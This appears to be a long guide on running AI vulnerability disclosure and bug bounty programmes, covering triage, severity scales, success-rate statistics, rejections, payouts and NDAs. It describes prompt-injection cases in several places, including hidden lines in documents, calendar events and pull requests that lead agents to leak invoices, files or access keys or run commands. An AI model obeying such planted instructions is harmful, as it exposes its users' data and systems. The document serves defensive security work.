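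Reviewing a random sample of closed reports helps, but a small sample misses many mistakes. If the provider closes 30 reports a week and a company engineer rereads three, the engineer has a 10% chance of seeing any particular mistake. Even if the provider wrongly closes five reports of the same flaw, the engineer has only about a 41% chance of seeing at least one.

The engineer should therefore also read every report that the provider closes as intended behaviour if the reporter says that one person can access another's data. The engineer should also read any second report of something the provider has already dismissed. Under the first rule, Lovable's security team would have read the report of 22 February.

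Reporters also need a way to appeal to the company's own staff. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* tells support workers to send people who disagree with a decision back to their HackerOne report, and not to review it again themselves. That is sensible because support workers may not be able to judge a vulnerability. But a company engineer then has to read the objection on HackerOne, because it isn't really an appeal if only the analyst who closed the report sees it.

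A reporter can often tell who made the decision because HackerOne labels each person as one of its own analysts or a member of the company's staff. If only HackerOne's analysts have replied, the reporter can ask for someone at the company to confirm that the behaviour is intended. The company should promise in its policy to answer such requests within a set number of days, and give an address for them that bypasses the provider.

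## Deciding whether a report is valid and how severe it is

Once somebody has opened a report, triage can begin. Six questions decide most cases:

1. Can the company reproduce it? The triager follows the reporter's steps on the same version of the product, with the same settings, and counts how often the attack works.
2. Did the attacker cross a security boundary? The triager compares what the attacker could do before the attack with what they could do afterwards.
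3. What can the system touch? This means every tool, file and account the AI can use without asking a person.
4. Who gets hurt? A customer who makes a chatbot insult them has harmed nobody else.
5. Does the victim have to do anything? An attack that needs someone to click a link fails if they don't.
6. Does the company already know about it?

If no boundary was crossed, the report may still describe a flaw, and the triager should pass it to the people who handle safety reports.

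Checking for known issues is quick enough to do early, but it is easy to get wrong. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, which suggests treating two reports as duplicates if one fix would stop both. Brown and Jaycox found this kind of rule hard to apply to jailbreaks, because it is often unclear whether two of them are the same. Microsoft may also refuse a bounty for any class of vulnerability against which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". That is reasonable for a few months, but without an end date a company could turn away every report of that class for years. The triager should also check whether the company thought it had already fixed the problem. If so, the new report is evidence that the fix has failed, as happened at Lovable.

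### The same injection in different products

Suppose an attacker hides a line in a document telling any AI that reads it to find the user's latest invoice and send it to the attacker. The user then asks an assistant to summarise the document. The damage depends almost entirely on what the assistant can do. The last column of the table gives the severity on Microsoft's scale for AI vulnerabilities.

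| What the assistant can do | What the hidden line achieves | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The reply claims that the assistant sent the invoice, but it sent nothing | Content issue, with no severity rating |
| Read mail and show links | The reply contains a link that passes the invoice details to the attacker if the user clicks it | Important |
| Read and send mail without asking | The attacker receives the invoice | Critical |
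| Run commands on the user's computer without asking | The attacker can take any file the user can open, or install a program | Critical |

Microsoft's Copilot works across the Microsoft 365 suite and acts for users throughout an organisation. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* points out that this broad access is the product's main selling point and also what makes a successful injection so serious.

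A triager needs a current list of each assistant's tools. When the company adds a tool, it should review closed injection reports, because an injection that was harmless before may now be serious.

### Microsoft's and Google's scales

Microsoft introduced its scale in August 2023 with *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. If prompt injection lets an attacker take another user's data or act with that user's privileges, Microsoft rates the flaw Critical when the victim does not have to do anything and Important when the victim has to click something. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats the report as a content issue and assesses it separately.

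On the same scale, poisoning a model's training data is Critical if the model makes decisions about other users or shows them its output, but Low if it affects only the attacker. For attacks that extract information, the rating depends on how confidential the information is. Extracting another user's confidential input from a model is Important, while copying a model whose design is already public is Low.

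Microsoft never treats extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, however confidential the prompt is. The engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, one of which used prompt injection to expose the system prompt. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft closed all four because they did not meet its published criteria. Russell could have looked up in advance that Microsoft would reject the system prompt report, though he might reasonably think the rule is wrong.

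Google assessed AI reports on two separate measures until October 2025. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, as well as the number of users at risk. Probability covered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID or access to their device, and how likely the victim was to notice. The two measures together set the reward:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
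|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

Rating reports by both impact and probability works well for Donald's suspicion about Eurostar's conversation identifiers. A script in another customer's chat could have had a high impact, but the attacker would have had to guess a long random string. A report rated high impact and low probability would have earned $1,337, a tenth of the maximum.

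Microsoft and Google can disagree about the same attack, such as the hidden line in a CV that fools David C's recruiting tool. The candidate takes no data and arguably performs no privileged action, so this would probably be a content issue on Microsoft's scale. Google's rules accepted injections into tools whose output is "used to make decisions that directly affect victim users", and the other applicants seem to fit that description. Google's answer is better here, because the tool's whole purpose is to choose among applicants.

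Google now has a separate programme for AI products. SecurityWeek describes a single reward table that sorts flaws by what the attack does and how important the product is. A flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Gemini and up to $15,000 in a standard one such as AI Studio. Probability no longer seems to be a separate factor, so the new table is closer to Microsoft's.

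Microsoft's scale is quick to use, and two triagers will usually reach the same rating. But its top rating is broad, so one stolen invoice and a complete takeover of a computer are both Critical. The scale also does not account for how many people are at risk, although Microsoft says it considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. A small company could start with Microsoft's rating, then use Google's older questions about how many people a flaw affects and what an attacker needs to exploit it to decide which Critical reports to fix first.

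Neither scale rates jailbreaks. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed a shared way to score them, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. It was drafting the method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

### Attacks that work only some of the time

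All of this assumes that the triager can reproduce the attack. Google's staff sometimes could not, even with a well-written report and a clear video. Brown and Jaycox explain that closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and that a flaw may disappear and return as the company adjusts the model.

Chance also affects whether a triager sees an attack succeed, and the triager can calculate its effect. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). A triager needs 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

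| Success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at two minutes per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 2% | 98% | 149 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

An analyst who spends 24 minutes on a report, roughly the average at HackerOne, has time to try the attack by hand 12 times. If the attack works 2% of the time, they would miss it almost four times out of five, and might then write in good faith that they could not reproduce it.

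In March 2026, OpenAI announced a 50% threshold for its safety bounty. Within the programme, the threshold applies only to harmful actions and data theft through hijacked agents such as ChatGPT Agent.

The programme's detailed rules are more flexible than that announcement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes them as requiring flaws to be "consistently reproducible" but also accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The researcher has to show that the result was not a fluke. So a reporter with a serious attack that works 2% of the time should submit it and cite this exception.

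Setting a minimum success rate for reported attacks mainly saves triage time. If an attack works half the time, a triager can check it in a few minutes, and engineers can easily tell whether their fix has stopped it.

But an attack can do harm even if it works less than half the time. Someone who emails a hidden instruction to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail can expect 200 victims at a 2% success rate. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar objection about weapons, since a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. That is a good argument about jailbreaks, which a person can retry in private, but OpenAI's 50% rule doesn't cover jailbreaks. A low success rate is less useful to an attacker with a single target who would notice the failed attempts, and few people would overlook 200 strange emails.

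Success rates also change when the attacker improves the attack. The security blog Embrace The Red describes an attack on Claude that worked on the first try and then failed for a long time, until the blog's author reworded it. A triager who tested the weaker wording would have underestimated the danger.

Even a 50% threshold is hard to apply with only a few tries. If the triager makes ten tries and requires at least five successes, an attack that works 60% of the time will fail the test about 17% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time will pass about 37% of the time. With 100 tries and at least 50 required successes, these error rates fall to about 2% and 3%.

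The best solution is to have the reporter count how many attempts succeed, since they already have a working set-up. They can send a script with the results of, say, 200 tries. If four succeeded, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 5%. The triager can then run the same script overnight instead of spending five hours at a keyboard. But the company has to permit this kind of testing. Anthropic's research guidelines prohibit tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", so a careful researcher may wonder whether 200 tries are too many.

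The threshold should also fall as the harm rises. A company might require a 50% success rate if an attack adds a false calendar entry and 10% if it reveals one email, but accept any repeatable success if the attacker can run code on the victim's computer. If the triager never sees the attack work, they should report the number of tries, because 20 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 14%, while 149 are good evidence that the rate is below 2% under those conditions.

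### Closing a report as expected behaviour

Sometimes the company reproduces everything in the report and still closes it, because the product is working as designed or the attack is outside the company's threat model. A threat model describes the attackers a company defends against and what it assumes they can already do.

It is reasonable to treat a report as an ordinary bug if the attacker gains nothing new. For example, under the Model Context Protocol, an assistant can start a connector, which the protocol calls a server, as a program on the user's own computer. A malicious server can run any code as soon as it is started. Showing that it can also crash the assistant adds little, so the project handles such reports as ordinary bugs. They count as vulnerabilities if an attacker can reach the same code over a network or escape from a sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain a program.

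Other reports are closed by mistake. *Claude Pirate*, a post on Embrace The Red, describes how a malicious document could make Claude upload a user's private data to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The researcher reported this on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. The researcher objected in the post that safety protects people from accidents, while security protects them from adversaries. On 30 October, Anthropic agreed that such data theft was in scope and blamed a process error.

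The first decision classified the report by its cause, a model following instructions it should have ignored, rather than by what the attacker gained, which was another user's data. Accepting the report did not solve the problem everywhere. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor used the same route to take files from users of Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that Cowork allowed connections only to approved addresses, which included Anthropic's own.

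A dispute about Claude's desktop extensions is harder. These packages connect the Claude app to other programs and run with the user's full privileges. In February 2026 the security firm LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Its researchers had put instructions in a Google Calendar event and asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to an extension that can run commands, and the extension ran the researchers' code. LayerX gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10, the maximum.

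Anthropic declined to fix a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions because it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company described the extensions as local development tools that users choose to install and give permissions to. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has also allowed the tools to run without asking first, and compared installing them to installing any third-party software.

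LayerX's principal researcher, Roy Paz, replied that AI tools need deep access to be useful, but their makers do not consider themselves responsible when someone abuses it. He wants the industry to agree on who secures each layer. LayerX also argued that there is never a good reason to skip asking the user at least once before passing calendar data to a tool that runs commands.

According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), nobody disputed what LayerX had found. The question is what the users had agreed to. Anthropic's comparison with third-party software fits a malicious extension, but the extensions in this case did what their makers intended. The malicious text came from a calendar event, and a user who lets Claude run commands has not obviously agreed to let anyone who can add an event to their calendar run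 commands too.

Anthropic's point about the missing confirmation step is better. If the app clearly warns users that text from strangers could trigger commands once they turn off confirmation, they have accepted that risk, and closing the report was justified. If it only tells them that Claude will stop asking for confirmation, they have agreed to less than Anthropic suggests.

The score of 10 also implies too much certainty. It reflects the worst result, not how many people have this combination of tools and permissions. On Google's older grid, the flaw would have rated high for impact but perhaps only medium or low for probability. On Microsoft's scale, it would be Critical, or Important if asking Claude to deal with the calendar counts as user interaction.

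Two months later, the security firm OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which criticised the Model Context Protocol itself. Anthropic's code for developers starts a local server by running whatever command is in the configuration. If an app lets an outsider edit that configuration, the outsider can run commands on the machine. OX ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten affected products.

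Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and said developers who use the code are responsible for checking what goes into it. Flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collected similar answers that several other companies gave OX. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI apps, also said app developers should check untrusted input. Google called the behaviour a known issue in its Gemini command-line tool and planned no fix in the near term. Cursor pointed out that its users must approve changes to the configuration.

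Anthropic is mostly right about the classification. A function for starting programs has to start programs, and the security boundary is crossed in the app that lets a stranger choose which program to start. For example, OX found that an attacker could plant text in the code editor Windsurf that led it to run commands without any action by the user. That is clearly a vulnerability in Windsurf, however the protocol's behaviour is classified.

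A company can decide that a report does not describe a vulnerability and still improve the product. According to flyingpenguin, OX had proposed four changes, including a list of permitted commands and a setting that developers would have to turn on before using risky configurations. That setting would stop some careless developers with very little trouble for careful ones. When OX published, only three of the ten products it listed had a patch, so leaving each developer to fix the problem was not working well. Anthropic did add a warning to its security documentation that developers should use this kind of connection with caution. By then it no longer had sole charge of the protocol, because it had donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

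### Rejections and appeals

Most people who submit a report will get a rejection. About one in six of the first 140 or so reports about Google's generative AI products led to a change, which Brown and Jaycox say is close to the rate for Google's bounties in general. Companies should therefore take the most care in writing rejections.

The Claude Pirate rejection pointed to the policy page and called the problem a safety issue. A better message tells the reporter what the company tested, which rule it applied and what evidence would change its mind. For a calendar assistant that can run commands, it might read:

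> We tested the attack in report 2041 on version 4.2, and it worked in 31 of 60 tries. We are closing the report as expected behaviour under rule 7 of our policy because the attack works only if the user has turned off confirmation for commands, and the settings page warns that calendar events from other people could then run commands. We will reopen the report if you can make the attack work with confirmation on, or turn confirmation off without the user's knowledge. We agree that the warning is easy to miss, and we will move it to the top of the page by 1 July. [Name] in product security made this decision. If you disagree, you can reply by 30 June, and another engineer will review the report and answer within ten business days. We do not object if you publish your findings.

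A researcher whose report is rejected has no fix to wait for before publishing. OX told Anthropic it would publish, and Anthropic did not object, but Anthropic's bounty policy asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability until they have written confirmation. A company that rejects a report because it doesn't consider the issue a vulnerability should include that confirmation in the rejection.

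The company should give an appeal to a reviewer who did not make the first decision and who knows what the product is meant to do. The reviewer should first find out what the two sides disagree about. If they disagree about whether the attack works, they can run it together on a call. If they disagree about whether it crosses a boundary, the reviewer should ask the product's designers what they intended and check what the company has told users. If they disagree only about severity, the company can go ahead with the fix while they resolve it.

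One appeal per report is enough unless the reporter has new evidence, because unlimited appeals would take time from other people's reports. If a serious disagreement remains, the company can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for an opinion or use an independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues proposed. Reporters also need help finding the right reviewer. The Model Context Protocol project has a group whose duties include being a known contact for people who have filed a report and cannot reach the right maintainers.

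When a reviewer overturns a decision, the company should search for other reports it closed for the same reason. A triager who has closed one case of data theft as a model safety issue has probably closed others the same way, and most of those reporters will not have appealed.

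## Designing a bounty programme

A company can run a good disclosure programme without paying anyone. Pen Test Partners reported Eurostar's flaws with no prospect of a reward, and academics often care more about publishing than about money. A bounty helps attract people who would otherwise work on something else. A company that offers one has to decide what to pay for, who may take part and what to ask of them in return.

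### Whether to pay

Microsoft's experience suggests that money brings in reports. After the company extended its bounties to flaws that had not previously qualified, including some in third-party components, it received more than 300 additional reports and paid over $800,000 for such flaws, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Some of those reports might have arrived anyway. Microsoft's latest annual total was a record $20 million for 562 researchers, compared with $17 million for 344 the year before, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000, so most of the growth came from paying more people.

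Another reason to pay, according to Anthropic, is that someone who finds a powerful jailbreak might sell it on a black market if no legitimate channel pays well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite this reason in their article on jailbreak disclosure.

### Security flaws, safety flaws or both

OpenAI's first bounty programme, in 2023, paid up to $20,000 for vulnerabilities and directed reports of model safety problems to a separate form, as described in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI still pays no bounty for most model safety problems, but it has added one programme for certain safety problems and another for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous biological information.

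Other companies were slower to pay for jailbreaks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, compared seven of them and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful questions. The table shows the main programmes that pay for AI flaws in late 2026.

| Programme | What it pays for | Entry | Top reward |
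|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | Public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, ways around account bans | Public | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biology | By application | $50,000 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | By application | $35,000 |
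| Google AI programme | Harmful actions, data theft, model theft and similar effects | Public | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Vulnerabilities rated Moderate or higher | Public | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion |

OpenAI's security bounty has grown the most. The first large rise, in 2025, took the maximum payout to $100,000 (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*). The second, in November 2026, took it to $172,000. The highest base reward is still $100,000, for exceptional findings, and bonuses for good reports and loyal researchers make up the rest (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). An ordinary critical flaw in a core product earns up to $30,000 before bonuses.

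OpenAI's rise in bounty rates matters more to people who find lesser flaws, because the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and made up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. Other companies should do the same, because a researcher who has just missed a rise will be tempted to hold back the next report until there is another.

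The Safety Bug Bounty's top reward is $7,500, according to the journalist Quinn, less than a thirteenth of the top base reward for a security flaw. OpenAI will also consider a safety flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and the reporter can suggest "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition fits OpenAI's older objection that model safety problems are not discrete bugs. It is also hard for outsiders to meet, since they may be able to show that an agent harms people without knowing how OpenAI should retrain it.

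Anthropic divides the work similarly. Its public bounty covers vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic pays $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk, and may pay the same for a flaw that another company fixes. A separate programme covers jailbreaks on biological threats. Its top reward rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025, and is now $35,000. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic promises accepted participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the current safeguards, so they don't have to pay for thousands of test messages.

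Google does not pay bounties for jailbreaks. It argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it asks users to report bad answers with the buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could flag an answer but not describe the method that produced it. They also dispute Google's argument, saying that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, a report of a new method is worth paying for even though people will find more jailbreaks.

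### Fixed prices and discretion

A published price list lets researchers estimate what a finding is worth before they look for it. On Google's list, for example, a flaw that lets an attacker steal sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in other products, SecurityWeek reports. If a flaw fits both the security table and the abuse table, Google's panel pays the higher amount, so researchers don't have to argue about which kind of flaw it is.

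Microsoft bases Copilot rewards on the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. Researchers whose reports lead to a fix but earn no money may still get public credit and points towards a place on Microsoft's list of most valuable researchers.

Jailbreak bounties leave much more to the company's judgement. Anthropic grades answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric, and decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough to earn anything. OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial successes but does not say how it sets them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have a reason to grade harshly, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They want companies to publish their rubrics and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

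A company can publish the general criteria of its biology rubric and keep the biological details private, since those could show readers which facts a weapon-maker most needs. Anthropic has published general criteria for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its draft scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. The scale doesn't set payments, but if a bounty programme used the same rule, reporters could work out the minimum payment to expect.

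### What a reporter earns

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on a finding, has a 10% chance that the company will accept it, and would receive $5,000 if it did. The expected reward is $500, or $12.50 an hour. The researcher must pay for equipment, model access and taxes out of that.

Actual earnings also depend heavily on luck. Over ten such projects, or 400 hours, the researcher will win one reward on average but has a 35% chance of winning none. A larger prize may not raise the hourly average. Somebody who expects to need 200 hours for a universal jailbreak, with a 5% chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000, also earns an average of $12.50 an hour.

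A company can improve these figures without raising its top reward. Suppose four of the ten projects fail because the flaw is out of scope, and clearer rules would have let the researcher see this after one hour instead of 40. Suppose also that in three others the researcher finds a real problem that falls short of the full standard, and the company starts paying $1,000 for each of those findings.

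| | Hours for ten projects | Total reward | Reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 400 | $5,000 | $12.50 |
| Clearer scope | 244 | $5,000 | $20.49 |
| Partial payment | 400 | $8,000 | $20.00 |
| Both | 244 | $8,000 | $32.79 |

Clearer scope raises the researcher's hourly pay by almost two-thirds and leaves the company with four fewer reports to reject. The company only has to spend time writing the rules. To raise hourly pay as much through larger bounties alone, it would have to offer about $8,200 per accepted report. Partial payment costs the company $3,000 in this example, but it cuts the researcher's risk of earning nothing over ten projects from 35% to less than 1%.

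Anthropic has used partial payment. It invited the public to get past eight levels of safeguards, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. Only one of those teams had a fully universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline one, and two got through with several different jailbreaks.

The prize money averaged $162 per participant. HackerOne doesn't say how long they worked, but in an earlier test of the same kind of safeguard, Anthropic estimated that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each. If people in the challenge spent as long, they earned about $10 an hour on average. Nearly all of them earned nothing. Many probably took part for fun or to learn, so a bounty with low pay may still work, but the company is relying on people who can afford to work for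 nothing.

The same arithmetic explains why bounties attract careless reports. Someone who has an AI tool write a report in five minutes, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000, can expect to earn $60 an hour, almost five times what the careful researcher makes. Requiring a proof of concept lowers that hourly return because each attempt takes longer. Raising the reward alone would encourage careless and careful reporters equally.

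### The June 2026 critique

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports these programmes but argues that they are too narrow and unambitious. As of June 2026, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six reports. Its average payout over the latest three months was $250, the minimum reward.

The essay dates OpenAI's programme to July 2025, but the company announced its public launch on 25 March 2026, so it may have run privately first. Six rewards would be very few for eleven months, but less surprising for the first three months after a public launch.

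The six rewards are hard to interpret without knowing how many reports OpenAI received. If 36 people had sent one each, six rewards would match the rate of about one in six that Brown and Jaycox found for Google's AI reports. If 3,600 had, then either nearly all of them misunderstood the rules or OpenAI was being very strict. According to the essay, the likeliest explanation is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust, but it may also be that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI is trying to keep payouts down. OpenAI could help outsiders judge between these explanations, without helping attackers, by publishing how many reports it received, how many it rejected for each reason, and what it paid.

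One proposal is for companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reason for each decision. They would have to leave out most jailbreaks related to biological weapons. Reports of hijacked agents are easier to include because a company can describe an attack it has already fixed.

Another complaint is that researchers must apply to join the two jailbreak programmes, though not the Safety Bug Bounty. Both companies ask applicants about their experience. They have good reason to vet people, since Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biological questions for testing. But experience is an imperfect measure of skill, and selecting for it excludes newcomers with no track record. The essay proposes letting newcomers demonstrate their methods in a test environment with no sensitive information. The company could use a harmless set of forbidden questions there and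 reveal the real ones only to people who passed.

The essay gave OpenAI's biology reward as $25,000, for a programme lasting about three months. That changed on 9 July, when OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent, with applications accepted at any time. Participants must still sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they learn.

### Confidentiality terms

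OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal anything else, including jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may publish the data they submit, with no time limit.

Neither company gives much explanation. Anthropic writes that the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality, and OpenAI's announcement only lists the NDA as a condition. But there are good reasons for secrecy where biological weapons are concerned. Until the company has fixed a jailbreak, anyone who learns of it can use it to get dangerous instructions. Once published, those instructions stay dangerous even after the fix, because nobody can withdraw them. The test questions show what the company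 most fears, and someone who has them could tune a jailbreak to pass the test without making it work on anything else.

Those arguments support keeping the questions and the harmful answers secret permanently, but they are much weaker for a general description of a method that no longer works. The best reasons to keep even that description secret are that a small change might revive the jailbreak, or that it might still work on another company's model. In the second case, though, the other company needs to know about the jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the agreements do not clearly allow the researcher to inform that company.

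Anthropic already offers better terms in other programmes. In its public bounty, it asks researchers to agree on when to publish and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. In July 2026 it opened an unpaid programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks in its model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish once the timing is agreed, and warn other affected companies.

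Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the biology and hacking programmes to outside pressure, because the hacking programme followed a US government intervention that cut off access to Fable 5. That pressure probably explains the timing, but the two fields also differ in how quickly defenders can respond. Defenders who learn which software flaws a hacking jailbreak can expose may be able to fix them within days, while there is no comparably quick way to protect people from a new pathogen.

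A permanent non-disclosure clause can lead researchers to publish a finding instead of reporting it, because they have to sign before knowing whether the company will accept it. Suppose someone thinks they have a universal jailbreak for Claude and puts their chance of the full $35,000 at 10%. They would give up the right to discuss their work for an expected $3,500. If Anthropic then judged the jailbreak not detailed enough, they would get no money and still be unable to publish. If they posted it on X instead, they would get recognition the same day and probably a quick fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers choose X. When they do, attackers learn of the method at the same time as the company.

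Nobody has counted how many people refuse a bounty because it requires an NDA. The evidence is mainly the two authors' experience and Hacker News comments about OpenAI's biology bounty, where one commenter interested in the subject called signing an NDA in this area "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has also questioned why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

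People outside the bounty programmes can report through the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* instead of signing a programme's agreement or posting on X. The form would be a better alternative if Anthropic stated there what reporters may publish afterwards.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose limiting NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers. A clause along those lines could read:

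> 1. Never publish the test questions or any answer that could help someone make a weapon.
> 2. Do not publish the full prompts without our written consent.
> 3. You may describe your method in general terms once we have fixed the problem or 90 days after your report, whichever comes first. If we think this would still be dangerous, we will explain why and ask you to wait until a specific date.
> 4. You may report the problem at any time, in confidence, to another developer whose model it affects or to a responsible government body.
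> 5. These rules still apply if we reject your report, except that you do not have to wait 90 days to describe a method we have told you is harmless.

The third paragraph leaves the company with some risk, because a skilled reader might reconstruct the jailbreak from a general description. The company accepts that risk to hear about jailbreaks it would otherwise first see on X.

### When a bounty is the wrong first step

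In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute gave advice on running bounty programmes for jailbreaks and other safeguard bypasses. They welcomed such programmes but warned that having one doesn't in itself make a model safer.

According to the advice Rowe summarises in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the main condition for a bounty programme is that the developer already has mature security management and a working disclosure process. Without these, it might not handle the reported bypasses properly. The advice also recommends reviewing the product internally and dealing with the weaknesses this uncovers before launch. A company that skips this step will pay outsiders to report weaknesses its own staff could have found in a week.

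According to Infosecurity Magazine, the rest of the advice is to define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs. The two bodies left some of the hardest questions open, including what incentives to offer, how public a programme should be, and how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a customer will use the model.

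Triage can be expensive. If a company accepts one report in ten and spends three hours on each, it needs 30 hours of staff time for every reward it pays. A company that has budgeted only for the rewards will soon have a backlog.

An unpaid reporting channel has to work before a company adds a bounty, as the case of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) shows. Its bounty programme excludes problems with its models and directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. If SpaceXAI had offered $50,000 for such reports, more of them would have gone to the same inbox.

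A company is probably ready for a bounty when it has answered every unpaid report on time for several months and has fixed the serious flaws it already knew about. It can then invite a few researchers to test one product, track how many hours staff spend on their reports, and open the programme to everyone once it can keep up. Anthropic followed roughly this order. It ran an unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme before its public bounty, and its jailbreak bounty was invitation-only before it took applications.

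If the company still receives too many reports, it can suspend payments but keep accepting reports. It should pay the old rates for all reports it received before the change, because those researchers relied on its offer when they did the work.

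## Fixing the flaw, warning other companies and publishing

After a company pays someone for reporting a flaw, it still has to protect users by fixing the flaw, finding out whether other companies have the same one, and telling the people affected.

### What "fixed" can mean

In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic that he could hijack Claude Code Security Review, an AI agent that checks proposed changes to software on GitHub. The agent read text that any outsider could write, followed instructions hidden in it, and published its owner's access keys. Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then found the same weakness in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

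Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the finding but responded differently, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic removed one of its agent's commands. Google added warnings to its agent's system prompt. GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Anthropic also warned in its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes, as Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*.

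Guan objects that the agents still handle strangers' text in the same place as powerful tools and secret keys. He expected a reworded attack to work on Anthropic's agent, although he had not tried a full bypass after the change. He proposes giving each agent only the tools and keys its job requires.

A company could call any of these measures a fix, so it should tell the reporter which kind it has made.

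| Kind of fix | How to check it | What to tell the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Repeat the original attack, then search the code for the same mistake elsewhere | Which version has the patch, and whether users must install it |
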